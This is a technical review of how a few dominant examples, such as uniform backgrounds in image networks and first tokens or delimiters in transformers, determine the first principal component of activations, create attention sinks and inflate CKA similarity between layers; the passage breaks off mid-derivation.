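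However, overall accuracy is not very sensitive to changes on a small share of the images. If 2% of images are dominant, misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most two percentage points. If accuracy on those images fell from 94% to 84%, overall accuracy would fall by 0.2 points, not much more than the differences between seeds. Testing whether the component matters for dominant images therefore requires measuring accuracy on those images separately. An even better test would be to delete the component from a trained network's activations and see which predictions change.

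The best evidence that a network does use such a background comes from a different line of work. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked its loss on every training image. The images whose loss changed most from one step to the next fell into recognisable groups with strong, simple features, such as a bright blue sky. This sky appears mostly behind planes, so the rule "sky means plane" is useful at first, but it is badly wrong for the other images that contain sky.

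Rosenfeld and Risteski then passed a solid block of sky colour through the network at each stage of training, a test very close to the solid-image one. Early on, the norm of the block's features grew rapidly while the network learned to predict from the sky alone. The predictions then swung towards and away from "plane" (and, to a lesser extent, "ship") from step to step. Over time the norm slowly declined as the network came to rely on other features. They found much the same with many other inputs and a second type of network.

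In at least one network, a plain blue input had unusually large features and affected the predicted class. This makes it quite plausible that blue backgrounds become prominent because they help with classification early in training. It doesn't show that a fully trained network still depends on them, and the slow decline in the norm suggests that the dependence weakens. Rosenfeld and Risteski also didn't compute PC1, so their sky images may not be dominant examples in the sense used here. The argument applies only to blue backgrounds. White backgrounds dominated in another run, but there is no comparable result on how they might help a network.

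### Has another group found the same thing?

There seems to be no direct replication of the 2022 study. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in December 2022, and its entry in the journal's *Accepted papers* has no link to code, unlike many of the entries around it. Anyone repeating the work would probably have to rebuild it from the description, which is detailed enough for that. For now, the evidence that a few images with a shared background determine PC1 comes from one group's experiments, and the same three people also wrote the 2020 paper that the study explains.

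Davari and colleagues provide independent support for parts of this account. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 at two, four and five times the normal width and saw the patterns of layer similarity typical of wide networks. They then removed the patterns by further training, which changed accuracy by no more than 0.6 points at any of the three widths. They cite the dominant images as the explanation for such patterns, but did not check which images had the largest projections in their own networks.

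The more recent *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) looks for extremely large individual activations in several networks, including a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It reports that images of the same class have their large activations in the same positions, and that the positions differ between classes. The large activations are thus grouped by class rather than by background, and they point in many directions rather than one. In the two-group model, outliers that point in many directions need not produce a dominant PC1. This result is compatible with the earlier finding about backgrounds, because it concerns single neurons and the earlier finding concerns the length of the whole activation vector. A large activation in an image network is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that a few images with the same background dominate PC1.

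The settings are also narrow. The 2022 study used only 32 by 32 pixel images, and a single background colour can easily fill most of a picture that small. Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks on small datasets, partly because this combination is often unavoidable in medical imaging. They left much larger and more varied datasets, such as those used to train language models, to later research.

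## Which tokens dominate in transformers, and what are their large activations for?

In a transformer, the dominant examples are mostly the first tokens of texts. These tokens get huge activations almost regardless of which words they are, and in some models a few full stops, line breaks and short words do too. Researchers can say which layers produce these large values and how later layers use them, but they can't yet do so for dominant images.

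Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave massive activations their name. They count an activation as massive if its size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in the same layer output. When LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, processes a short sentence, a middle layer outputs about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600 and the median about 0.2. All of the massive ones lie in the same two of the 4,096 coordinates, and they belong to two tokens, the first in the text and the first full stop or line break. Other models have them at other tokens:

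| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, MPT, LLaMA2-13B |
| First token, and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B |
| First token, punctuation and line breaks, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

The dominant example is the whole token rather than a single large value in its activation vector. A token with values of about 2,560 and −1,510 in two coordinates has a norm of about 2,970, even if its other 4,094 values are ordinary.

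### How an early layer writes the large values

A transformer block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward layers. These layers are in the second block of LLaMA2-7B and the fourth and fifth blocks of Qwen2.5-7B. The values stay in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

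These feed-forward layers multiply together two linear functions of their input, one of which first passes through a smooth gating function. For the tokens that end up with massive activations, the gate leaves its input almost unchanged, so each output coordinate is a quadratic function of the input. In the few coordinates that become massive, one term dominates:

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

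where $h$ is the token's normalised activation vector, $s$ is a direction of length one, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large gain. All of these coordinates have nearly the same $s$. An ordinary token is almost at right angles to $s$, so this term adds very little to it, while a token with ten times the alignment gets a hundred times the output. The ratio between two massive coordinates, $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, doesn't depend on the token, so all the massive tokens move in the same direction, which is what lets them dominate PC1.

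*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that in Qwen3-4B, the normalisation step just before the feed-forward layer also contributes to the massive activations, because in that one layer it amplifies the first token much more than the others. The feed-forward layer still contributes most. But massive activations can arise without feed-forward layers. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model of about 7 billion parameters with attention layers in place of all the feed-forward layers, its largest activation still reached 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design. In the modified model, the values built up gradually over several layers.

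### Why the first token?

In these language models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own activations. Every later token's output is a weighted average over several tokens.

Averaging shortens vectors that don't point the same way. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model this by giving all the vectors in the average length one and any two of them the same expected dot product $\rho$. With attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the output is

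$$\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The first token has a single attention weight, equal to 1, so the length is 1. If $\rho = 0.3$, a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens gets a length of about 0.61. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average length after the first attention layer falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th. The next feed-forward layers can amplify this difference.

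As this account implies, the identity of the first word hardly matters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item at the first position in seven models, and at least 98% of the items produced massive activations in every model. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Punctuation marks and line breaks produce massive activations in a similar way, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves and so resemble a token with nothing before it. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li et al. (2026), who blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything earlier. This was enough to make other tokens attend heavily to the blocked token.

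### How a large value becomes an attention sink

An attention layer contains many heads, each with its own parameters. For each token, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Since the weights must sum to one, a head can't set them all to zero when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads instead give most of the weight to one token that carries little meaning, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token.

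Massive activations make this easy because of normalisation. Before each attention layer, Llama and Qwen models rescale every token's activation vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates (a learned scaling of each coordinate follows). In LLaMA2-7B, $\sqrt{d} = 64$. A token with values of 2,560 and −1,510 in its two massive coordinates has about 55 and −33 there after rescaling, while a value of 0.2 in another coordinate shrinks to about 0.004. The rescaled vector contains almost nothing except the two massive coordinates, whose ratio hardly varies. The token's key is therefore nearly the same in every text, whatever the token was, and a head can learn queries that reliably match it.

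*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that in LLaMA2-7B, tokens with massive activations attract attention but have comparatively small value vectors. If a sink's value vector were zero, a head that gave it 90% of the weight would output a tenth of the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. Because the sink's value vector is small, attending mostly to it has nearly the same effect as switching the head off.

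The best evidence for this explanation comes from models whose attention heads can switch off directly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models in which a learned gate multiplies each head's output by a factor computed from the current activations. With the gate, 6% of heads gave over 30% of their attention, on average, to a single position in the first half of a text, compared with 46% without it. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 186, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, stayed at 10.1. With a gate that didn't depend on the input, 41% of heads still concentrated their attention this way, so heads need to be able to switch off for some inputs and not for others. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier trained models with an extra learned key and value in the attention layers that belong to no token, and these models didn't develop massive activations.

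Massive activations are evidently a convenient way to make a sink in the standard design, but sinks can also exist without them. In one model with an additional normalisation step on each layer's output, the largest activation was only 520, yet 45% of heads had a sink and perplexity improved slightly to 9.8. In another model, which used a bounded function instead of normalisation, no activation exceeded 153 and 61% of heads had a sink.

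There is some evidence of the reverse, massive activations with few sinks. When the training loss covered only positions beyond the first 1,024, the largest activation rose to 38,470 while the share of heads with a sink fell to 13%. But the researchers measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, much shorter than the contexts those models had learned to predict from.

### Leaving tokens out

If first tokens determine PC1, it should collapse when they are removed. Delisle and Tan tested this on 128 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at 128 tokens. They computed PC1 from all the tokens at a middle layer, then again excluding the first positions and any special tokens, such as BOS. For two models that normally add a BOS token, they also ran the passages without it.

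| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Without first positions and special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama with its BOS token, 128 of roughly 10,000 rows (1.3%) account for almost the whole effect. In the two-group model, these rows would have to lie about 47 times the typical noise length from the rest to give Llama's 96.6%. Of the networks discussed so far, these two show the clearest dominance by a few examples.

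In Qwen and the two Pythia models, other tokens must also have massive activations. Delisle and Tan don't identify them, but their results allow a rough estimate of how many there are in Qwen. There, PC1 has about 770 times the variance of all other directions together before the first positions are excluded, and about 310 times after. If the variance in the other directions barely changes, the first positions supplied about 60% of the variance along PC1 and other tokens supplied 40%. If all massive tokens are also about equally far from the mean, the 128 passages contain around 90 of these other tokens, or fewer than one per passage.

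Raising the cut-off to 512 tokens increases the total number of tokens by 40%, but the same calculation then gives around 80. The extra massive tokens therefore seem to occur near the start of a passage rather than accumulate as it gets longer. This resembles LLaMA2-7B, where the first token and the first full stop or line break are massive. Punctuation and line breaks are the most likely candidates in Qwen too, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive tokens as almost always either first tokens or delimiters. Printing the tokens with the largest projections would quickly settle this.

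### Llama without its BOS token

Removing the BOS token from Llama-3.1-8B raises the PC1 share slightly, to 98.2%. The first ordinary word takes over its role, as expected if position is what matters. Peng and colleagues found that from the third block onwards, about 95% of heads have an attention sink at the first position, with or without BOS.

It is harder to explain why the PC1 share stays at 91.3% when the first position is excluded too, but the reason may lie in the first two blocks. The averages that Peng and colleagues report imply that, with BOS, about 37% of heads in the first block and 99% in the second have a sink at the first position. Without BOS, almost none do in either block. In Llama, the feed-forward layer that writes the large values is in the second block. When BOS is present, nearly every head in that block directs later tokens' attention to BOS, so no later token looks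 isolated. Without BOS, there is no sink yet, and a full stop that attends mainly to itself could trigger the same feed-forward layer as a first token does. This conjecture predicts that the additional massive tokens are mostly delimiters, which is easy to check.

Not every model can replace its BOS token in this way. Without it, Gemma-2-2B has a PC1 share of only 8.8%, and the share of heads in Mistral-7B-v0.3 with a sink at the first position drops from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to the model's sliding attention window, which prevents later parts of a text from attending directly to the first token, so the model comes to rely on the BOS token itself and not on the position. Gemma 2 uses such windows in every other layer, which might explain its similar behaviour.

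### Preventing the large values

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened in the network itself, rather than just leaving rows out of a calculation. In the first block of LLaMA3 8B, they zeroed the feed-forward layer's contribution to the BOS token and kept the attention layer's.

The BOS token's norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, whereas it normally grows to at least 100 times theirs. To measure how far a few directions dominate, they used the entropy of the shares of squared length along each singular direction, which is zero when one direction holds everything. It normally falls to 0.02 in the middle layers, but after the intervention it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5. The share of heads with a sink at the BOS token, normally 85% to 100%, fell to zero. In this model, then, the large values are necessary for both the dominant direction and the sinks. (Zeroing a layer's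 entire output at a token also removes anything else the layer wrote there, so the test is slightly broader than a removal of the massive activation alone.)

In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the large values build up in more than one stage, and the dominant direction disappears only when the intervention covers all the stages. Unlike in the other models, attention sinks survive the intervention in Pythia 410M. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues say only that the causes of sinks may depend on the model. The result is less puzzling given the specially trained models that have sinks without massive activations. Pythia 410M may have another way of marking the first token, though nothing yet shows what it is.

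Correlations across six models are consistent with this. The change in the BOS token's norm from layer to layer correlates at about −0.9 with entropy but only 0.58 with the share of heads that have a sink. This is roughly what one would expect, because a large enough norm forces one direction to dominate, as the theorem on norms shows, whereas heads have to learn to use the token as a sink.

### A constant that the model needs

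LLaMA2-7B depends heavily on its massive activations, but not on their exact values in a given text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 5.47 to infinity. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. Replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47. The massive activations therefore work like a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input.

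Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on PC1 itself. At a middle layer, they replaced every token's coordinate along PC1 with the overall mean. That mean is close to an ordinary token's value, so the replacement effectively removes the massive activation. In a second version, they used the mean at the same position in other texts, which keeps a large value at the first token. The table gives the prediction loss in nats, where an increase of 1 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of 2.7.

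| Model | Unchanged | Overall mean | Mean at same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Doing the same to a random direction changed the loss by at most about 0.01. The model therefore uses PC1, but in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, position alone supplies all the information the model uses from that coordinate. PC1 accounts for almost all the variance in these models but carries almost no usable information about what the text says.

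In Qwen, the position mean undoes only about two thirds of the damage. The exclusion results suggest that this is because averaging removes the difference between massive tokens and other tokens at the same position, which is a simpler explanation than PC1 carrying information about the text. Suppose that one text in 20 has a massive full stop at position 7. The replacement then gives all 20 texts about a twentieth of the massive value at that position, which is far too little for the full stop and far too much for the other 19 tokens. The position mean would therefore fail even if every massive token had exactly the same value, because the network also depends on which tokens are massive.

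Delisle and Tan ran both tests on six models, and all six results fit this explanation. The position mean restores the loss almost fully in the three models whose PC1 collapses without first and special tokens (GPT-2, Llama and Gemma-2-2B), and only partly in the other three. A better test for Qwen would use one mean for massive tokens and another for ordinary ones. The replacement in LLaMA2-7B did no harm, and it was close to this test because it included the massive values at the first full stop or line break.

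The timing of the damage also fits with attention sinks. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the output of the feed-forward layer in Llama's second block, the loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9. Restoring the original coordinate at the middle layer lowered it only to 10.8. By then the removal had already disrupted the layers in between, as one would expect if their heads rely on the sink. GPT-2 fits less well. Removing the component from the output of either of two early feed-forward layers left its loss essentially unchanged, although replacing the coordinate with the overall mean at the middle layer raised it by 0.8.

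### Patches and registers in vision transformers

Similarly, some image patches in vision transformers have norms far above the rest. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, Darcet et al. (2024) found that these patches are mostly in the background and that the network reuses them for internal computation. Darcet et al. therefore added registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, for the network to use instead.

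What the network stores there is less clear. Darcet and colleagues suggested that registers collect information about the whole image, according to Sun, Chen and colleagues, who instead found that the values of both massive activations and registers don't depend on the image. That would make them constants, as in language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that massive activations appeared in fixed coordinates but in varying patches. An image has no counterpart to the first token of a text, so position alone can't determine which patches have massive activations.

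Delisle and Tan measured the effect of registers on PC1 in DINOv2-base. They divided each image into 256 patches and left the registers out of the activation matrix.

| Version of DINOv2-base | PC1 share | Largest norm ÷ median norm |
|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 57 |
| Trained with four registers | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| One register added after training, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 |
| One register added after training, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 19 |

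The version with four registers is a separately trained network, so it could differ in other ways. The last two rows are better evidence of cause because they involve no retraining. Following a method by Jiang et al. (2025), Delisle and Tan found the neurons most active on high-norm patches and moved their output to an added token. Redirecting 50 neurons lowered the PC1 share as far as training with registers did.

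However, the large values have moved to a token that isn't a row of the matrix. Leaving out Llama's BOS token similarly lowers the PC1 share without changing the network. The images were also small photographs from CIFAR-100, so the exact percentages may differ for the larger images people usually run DINOv2 on.

### Position instead of background colour

Position and token type thus play the same role in language models as background colour does in convolutional networks, but they are much easier to predict. The colour can change with the random seed, so one has to examine the particular network to find it. For a language model, the first token is a safe guess, and the main uncertainty is whether delimiters also dominate.

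The evidence that the network uses the component is also stronger for transformers, because researchers have removed it from trained models and seen the loss rise. The closest test in image networks is penalising PC1 during training, which did not reduce accuracy. Transformers can also work without massive activations when gates or additional normalisation discourage them during training. A trained model may therefore depend on a component that an equally good model never develops.

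Another difference is that every text has a first token. Adding more varied images to a dataset could dilute a group with blue backgrounds, but adding more texts of the same length leaves the proportion of first tokens unchanged. Longer texts reduce it. Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share in Pythia-160M was 88% for pieces of 128 tokens, 67% for 512 and 33% for 2,049. The ratio of PC1's variance to the rest falls from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.5, or by a factor of roughly four each time the length quadruples. The two-group model predicts this pattern if each piece contains a fixed number of massive tokens. A language model's PC1 share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the texts were.

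## Do the same examples dominate from layer to layer?

When a few examples dominate the first principal component (PC1), they are mostly the same ones across many consecutive layers. In large image classifiers, the images with the largest projections onto PC1 at one layer also have the largest projections hundreds of layers later. In language models, the first token's large values stay in the residual stream from an early block to a late one. A standard similarity score for comparing layers gives PC1 so much weight that a few shared dominant examples can make two layers look almost identical.

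### How CKA compares two layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing neural networks, measures how similarly two layers arrange the same examples. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred activation matrices of the two layers. The table $K = XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of examples in the first layer, and $L = YY^\top$ does the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers:

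$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|},$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. The tables contain no information about individual neurons, so the layers can have different widths. Rotating a layer's activation space, or multiplying all its activations by the same number, doesn't change the score.

Replacing each matrix by its singular value decomposition gives

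$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \,(u_i^X \cdot u_j^Y)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the list of projections on the $i$th component, scaled to length one, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along that component. Each pair of components contributes its squared cosine times the product of the two components' variances, so a component with ten times the variance can count a hundred times as much.

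Take two layers in which PC1 holds 90% of the variance and 100 other components hold 0.1% each. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two PC1 projection lists, and suppose that the smaller components of each layer are unrelated to everything in the other. Only the PC1 pair then contributes to the numerator, which is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times c^2 = 0.81c^2$. The denominator is $0.9^2 + 100 \times 0.001^2 = 0.8101$, so

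$$\text{CKA} = \frac{0.81\,c^2}{0.8101} \approx 0.9999\,c^2.$$

The smaller components hold a tenth of the variance but have almost no influence on the score. Even if they matched as closely as is geometrically possible, the score would exceed $c^2$ by less than 0.003.

PC1 can have this effect with less than 90% of the variance. The next table gives the score for two layers whose PC1 lists are identical ($c = 1$) and whose other 100 components are equal in size and unrelated.

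| PC1 share in both layers | CKA |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 |
| 50% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.22 |

(Real layers usually have a few other fairly large components, which would lower these scores if they were unrelated too.)

If a few examples dominate PC1 in both layers, $c^2$ mainly depends on whether they are the same examples. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples dominates in each layer, all equally displaced, and that a fraction $\rho$ of the first layer's dominant examples also dominates in the second. Ignoring noise, the cosine between the projection lists is

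$$c = \frac{\rho-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If 1% of examples dominate in each of two layers and half of them are the same in both, the CKA between the layers is only 0.24. A CKA of 0.96 requires 98% of them to be the same. If the dominant examples are displaced by different amounts, the most extreme ones affect CKA the most, so the others can overlap less at the same CKA.

High CKA scores can also be an artefact of small samples. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared unrelated random matrices and found that the usual estimate of CKA approaches 1 as the number of columns grows relative to the number of rows. They quote an approximation of $P/(P+n+1)$ for two random matrices with $n$ rows and $P$ columns. With 256 images as rows and 4,096 neurons as columns, this is 0.94. Nguyen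 and colleagues used batches of 256 images, but they averaged an unbiased estimate over many batches, so this artefact doesn't explain the high scores in their networks.

### Block structure in image networks

Nguyen and colleagues (2020) computed CKA for every pair of layers in a network and plotted the scores as a heat map, with the layers in order along both axes. They counted every intermediate output as a layer, so a ResNet-164 can have a layer 500.

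In small networks, the map has a checkerboard pattern because outputs just after a residual connection resemble one another more than they resemble outputs inside a residual unit (the group of layers that one residual connection spans). In wider or deeper networks, a large square of very high scores, called the block structure, also appears, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. Its size and position varied between training runs, but it appeared in all the runs compared.

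The square in the CKA map is closely tied to PC1. In the layers inside it, PC1 explains a large part of the variance, and a map of the squared cosines between the layers' PC1 projections contains much the same square. When Nguyen and colleagues removed PC1 from each layer and recomputed CKA, the square nearly disappeared. In networks without such a square, the map of squared cosines looked little like the CKA map, and removing PC1 changed the CKA map very little.

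Nguyen and colleagues (2022) connected the square to particular images. In two ResNet-164s, they found that the same images dominated at layers 250 and 500. In networks without a block, the images with the largest projections were very different from one layer to the next. They displayed the top images but did not count how many of them two layers shared. But the high squared cosines suggest a large overlap, at least among the most extreme images.

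The removal test is even better evidence that the same images dominate throughout the block. Nguyen and colleagues chose which images to remove by their projections at layer 300 alone, yet removing the top 10% made the entire block disappear in all three training runs. If other images had dominated elsewhere in the block, part of it should have remained.

To test whether the blocks exist only because linear CKA gives large activations so much weight, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the dot products in $K$ and $L$ with two other kernels, or measures of similarity between examples. The cosine kernel ignores norms. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for nearby examples and close to 0 for distant ones. They tried $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 10 times the median distance between examples.

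For a small network, the heat maps looked similar with every kernel. For large networks they differed, and the linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks. After the researchers removed the dominant images, no kernel's map had a long run of similar layers, and the differences between kernels resembled those in the small network. The linear kernel therefore exaggerates the blocks, but the dominant images affect the other kernels too.

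The heat map also depends on the input images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had similar blocks for corrupted CIFAR-10 images and for CIFAR-100, whose photographs were collected the same way but show different classes. The maps looked very different for the microscope images of Patch Camelyon. One would expect this if the block depends on a visual property, such as a background colour, that is common in one kind of image and rare in another.

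### Why dominance can persist without residual connections

Residual connections are an obvious explanation for why the same images dominate from layer to layer. If an image has a very large activation vector $x$ and a residual unit adds a comparatively small $F(x)$, the sum $x + F(x)$ is still large and points in nearly the same direction.

Residual connections can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues also found blocks in networks trained without them. They showed this only for wide networks, since very deep ones don't train well without residual connections. It is therefore unknown whether dominance would persist through hundreds of layers without them.

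The way these networks normalise activations may partly explain why the same examples dominate from layer to layer. Batch normalisation rescales each channel by its standard deviation over the whole batch, so an image with ten times the typical activation in a channel still has roughly ten times the typical activation afterwards. Convolutions and ReLUs (functions that set negative values to zero) also turn larger inputs into proportionally larger outputs, apart from constant terms. A large activation can therefore pass from layer to layer unless the weights cancel its direction. Transformers normalise each token separately, which removes differences in norm at the input to every attention and feed-forward layer, so a large norm can persist mainly through the residual stream.

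### What do the layers in a block do?

Two layers in a block can have a CKA score near 1 even if everything except PC1 changes a lot between them. Other components do change, since the similarity falls once PC1 is removed from the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues also found that ReLUs set a similar proportion of values to zero inside and outside the block, so the layers inside it are about as nonlinear as the others.

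To see whether these changes help with classification, they trained a linear probe on every layer, which is a classifier that predicts an image's class from a weighted sum of that layer's activations. In networks without a block, probe accuracy rose steadily with depth, but inside a block it hardly improved. They also compared probes before and after each residual connection and found that the connections were important for preserving the information the probes used.

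They then deleted residual units one at a time, starting from the end of each stage. They left the residual connections in place, so each deleted unit's input passed straight to the next unit. Deleting units from the middle stage barely affected accuracy in networks with a block, but reduced it in networks without one. Across training runs, the drop in accuracy seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was.

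Many layers in a block are therefore close to redundant, at least for overall accuracy, but the dominant component may not be the cause. Blocks appear in networks that are large relative to their training data, and such networks might have more layers than they need for that reason alone. The penalty on PC1 could be used to separate these explanations, because it produces equally large networks without a block. If deleting layers from those networks also did little harm, spare capacity would be the better explanation.

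### PC1 through the depth of a transformer

The evidence for transformers is less direct because it comes from measurements of PC1's share and of token norms, not from a CKA map. Delisle and Tan measured the share at every depth of Pythia-160M, using about 66,000 token positions from 88 articles. They number the model's 12 blocks from 0.

| Output of | PC1 share |
|---|---|
| Embedding (before the first block) | 5.0% |
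| Block 0 | 9.8% |
| Block 1 | 21.0% |
| Block 2 | 59.4% |
| Block 3 | 92.7% |
| Block 4 | 93.3% |
| Block 7 | 90.8% |
| Block 9 | 78.1% |
| Block 10 | 45.4% |
| Block 11 | 64.0% |
| Final normalisation | 6.0% |

In three untrained copies of the model, the share stayed at about 4% to 5% throughout.

From block 4 to block 9, the ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance falls from 13.9 to 3.6. If the dominant tokens' activations stay the same, the variance outside PC1 must roughly quadruple, which is plausible because each block adds more to the residual stream. The next drop, from 3.6 to 0.8 in a single block, is too abrupt for that explanation and fits better with a late layer cancelling the large values, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in other models. The final normalisation then removes most of the remaining differences in length.

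The rise at the last block is harder to interpret. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that Qwen3-4B produces massive activations at the first token again in its last two layers, but doesn't explain why. Something similar could be happening in Pythia-160M, but the shares alone don't show whether the last block's PC1 has the same direction or the same dominant tokens as in the middle of the model.

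The evidence that the same token stays dominant is more direct for Qwen3-4B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* tracked the first token through the model on inputs of about 10 to over 1,000 tokens, including mathematics problems and open-ended text. The token's norm jumped at layer 7 on every input. Its norm and activation pattern then stayed nearly constant through the middle layers.

The large norms begin at a fixed layer in the other models too, ranging from layer 2 in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini to layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. The exact layer is sometimes debatable, as in Llama-3.1-8B, where the same work gives layer 6 but Delisle and Tan's test on the feed-forward layers points to the second block. The norm in Llama keeps growing after its first jump, so the largest jump may come later.

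At each of three depths of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan also removed the tokens whose norm was more than five times the median.

| Layer | PC1 share, all tokens | Tokens removed | PC1 share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% | 0.80% | 2.9% |
| 18 | 99.1% | 0.82% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 75.0% | 0.82% | 7.9% |

Each context was 128 tokens long, so one token per context would be 0.78% of all tokens. The removed tokens are therefore probably the first token of each context and very few others. Raising the cut-off to 20 times the median norm made no difference at layers 7 and 18, but at layer 30 it left almost all these tokens in. Their norms at layer 30 were mostly between 10 and 20 times the median, which fits with the lower PC1 share there.

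The ResNet-164 experiment is a stronger test of whether the same examples dominate throughout, because in this one Delisle and Tan chose the tokens separately at each layer. A stricter version would choose the tokens at layer 7 and remove those same tokens at layers 18 and 30. It would very likely give the same result, since the residual stream carries the large values forward from an early layer.

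### One coordinate that is large at every token

Layers can also look alike because of an outlier that isn't confined to a few examples. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared LLaDA-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly the same architecture. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. For each pair of layers, they took the cosine between the same token's uncentred activation vectors in the two layers and averaged it over all tokens.

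Some early layers of LLaDA were almost identical over ranges of more than 15 layers. Its coordinate 3,848 had values up to five times those of the next largest outlier. Leaving it out of the calculation removed much of the similarity, although LLaDA's layers remained more alike than Llama's. Leaving out Llama's largest coordinate hardly changed anything.

This resembles the effect of dominant examples, but LLaDA's coordinate is large at every token. Centring removes any value that all tokens share, so only the coordinate's variation between tokens could contribute to PC1 or CKA. In Llama, very few tokens have massive activations. The texts in this experiment were 2,048 tokens long, so one such token per text makes up about 0.05% of the average cosine but could determine nearly the whole CKA score. The two measures can therefore differ widely for the same model, and a high average cosine is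 not evidence that a few examples dominate.

The outlier also isn't the only reason LLaDA's early layers are similar. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two models of 160 million parameters identically, except that one learned by diffusion and the other by predicting the next token. The diffusion model had no such outlier, yet the average similarity among its first four layers was 0.877, compared with 0.818 in the next-token model.

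As in the image networks, similar layers were partly expendable. When half of all weights were removed, pruning LLaDA's early layers more heavily than its late ones gave scores 8.4% higher than the reverse, while in Llama it gave scores 8.4% lower. Removing the outlier, however, cut LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83% to zero.

### Can a few points make CKA misleading?

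Davari and colleagues criticise CKA because moving a subset of examples can change the score greatly. Murphy and colleagues summarise the criticism as saying that people can deliberately raise or lower CKA this way without changing what a network does.

The two-group model gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Take two layers whose activations are unrelated noise, spread evenly over $d = 100$ directions, so that CKA is 0. Now displace the same 1% of examples in both layers by ten times the typical noise length, which makes $x = 0.99$. The score becomes

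$$\frac{x^2}{(x+1/d)^2 + (d-1)/d^2} = \frac{0.980}{1.010} \approx 0.97.$$

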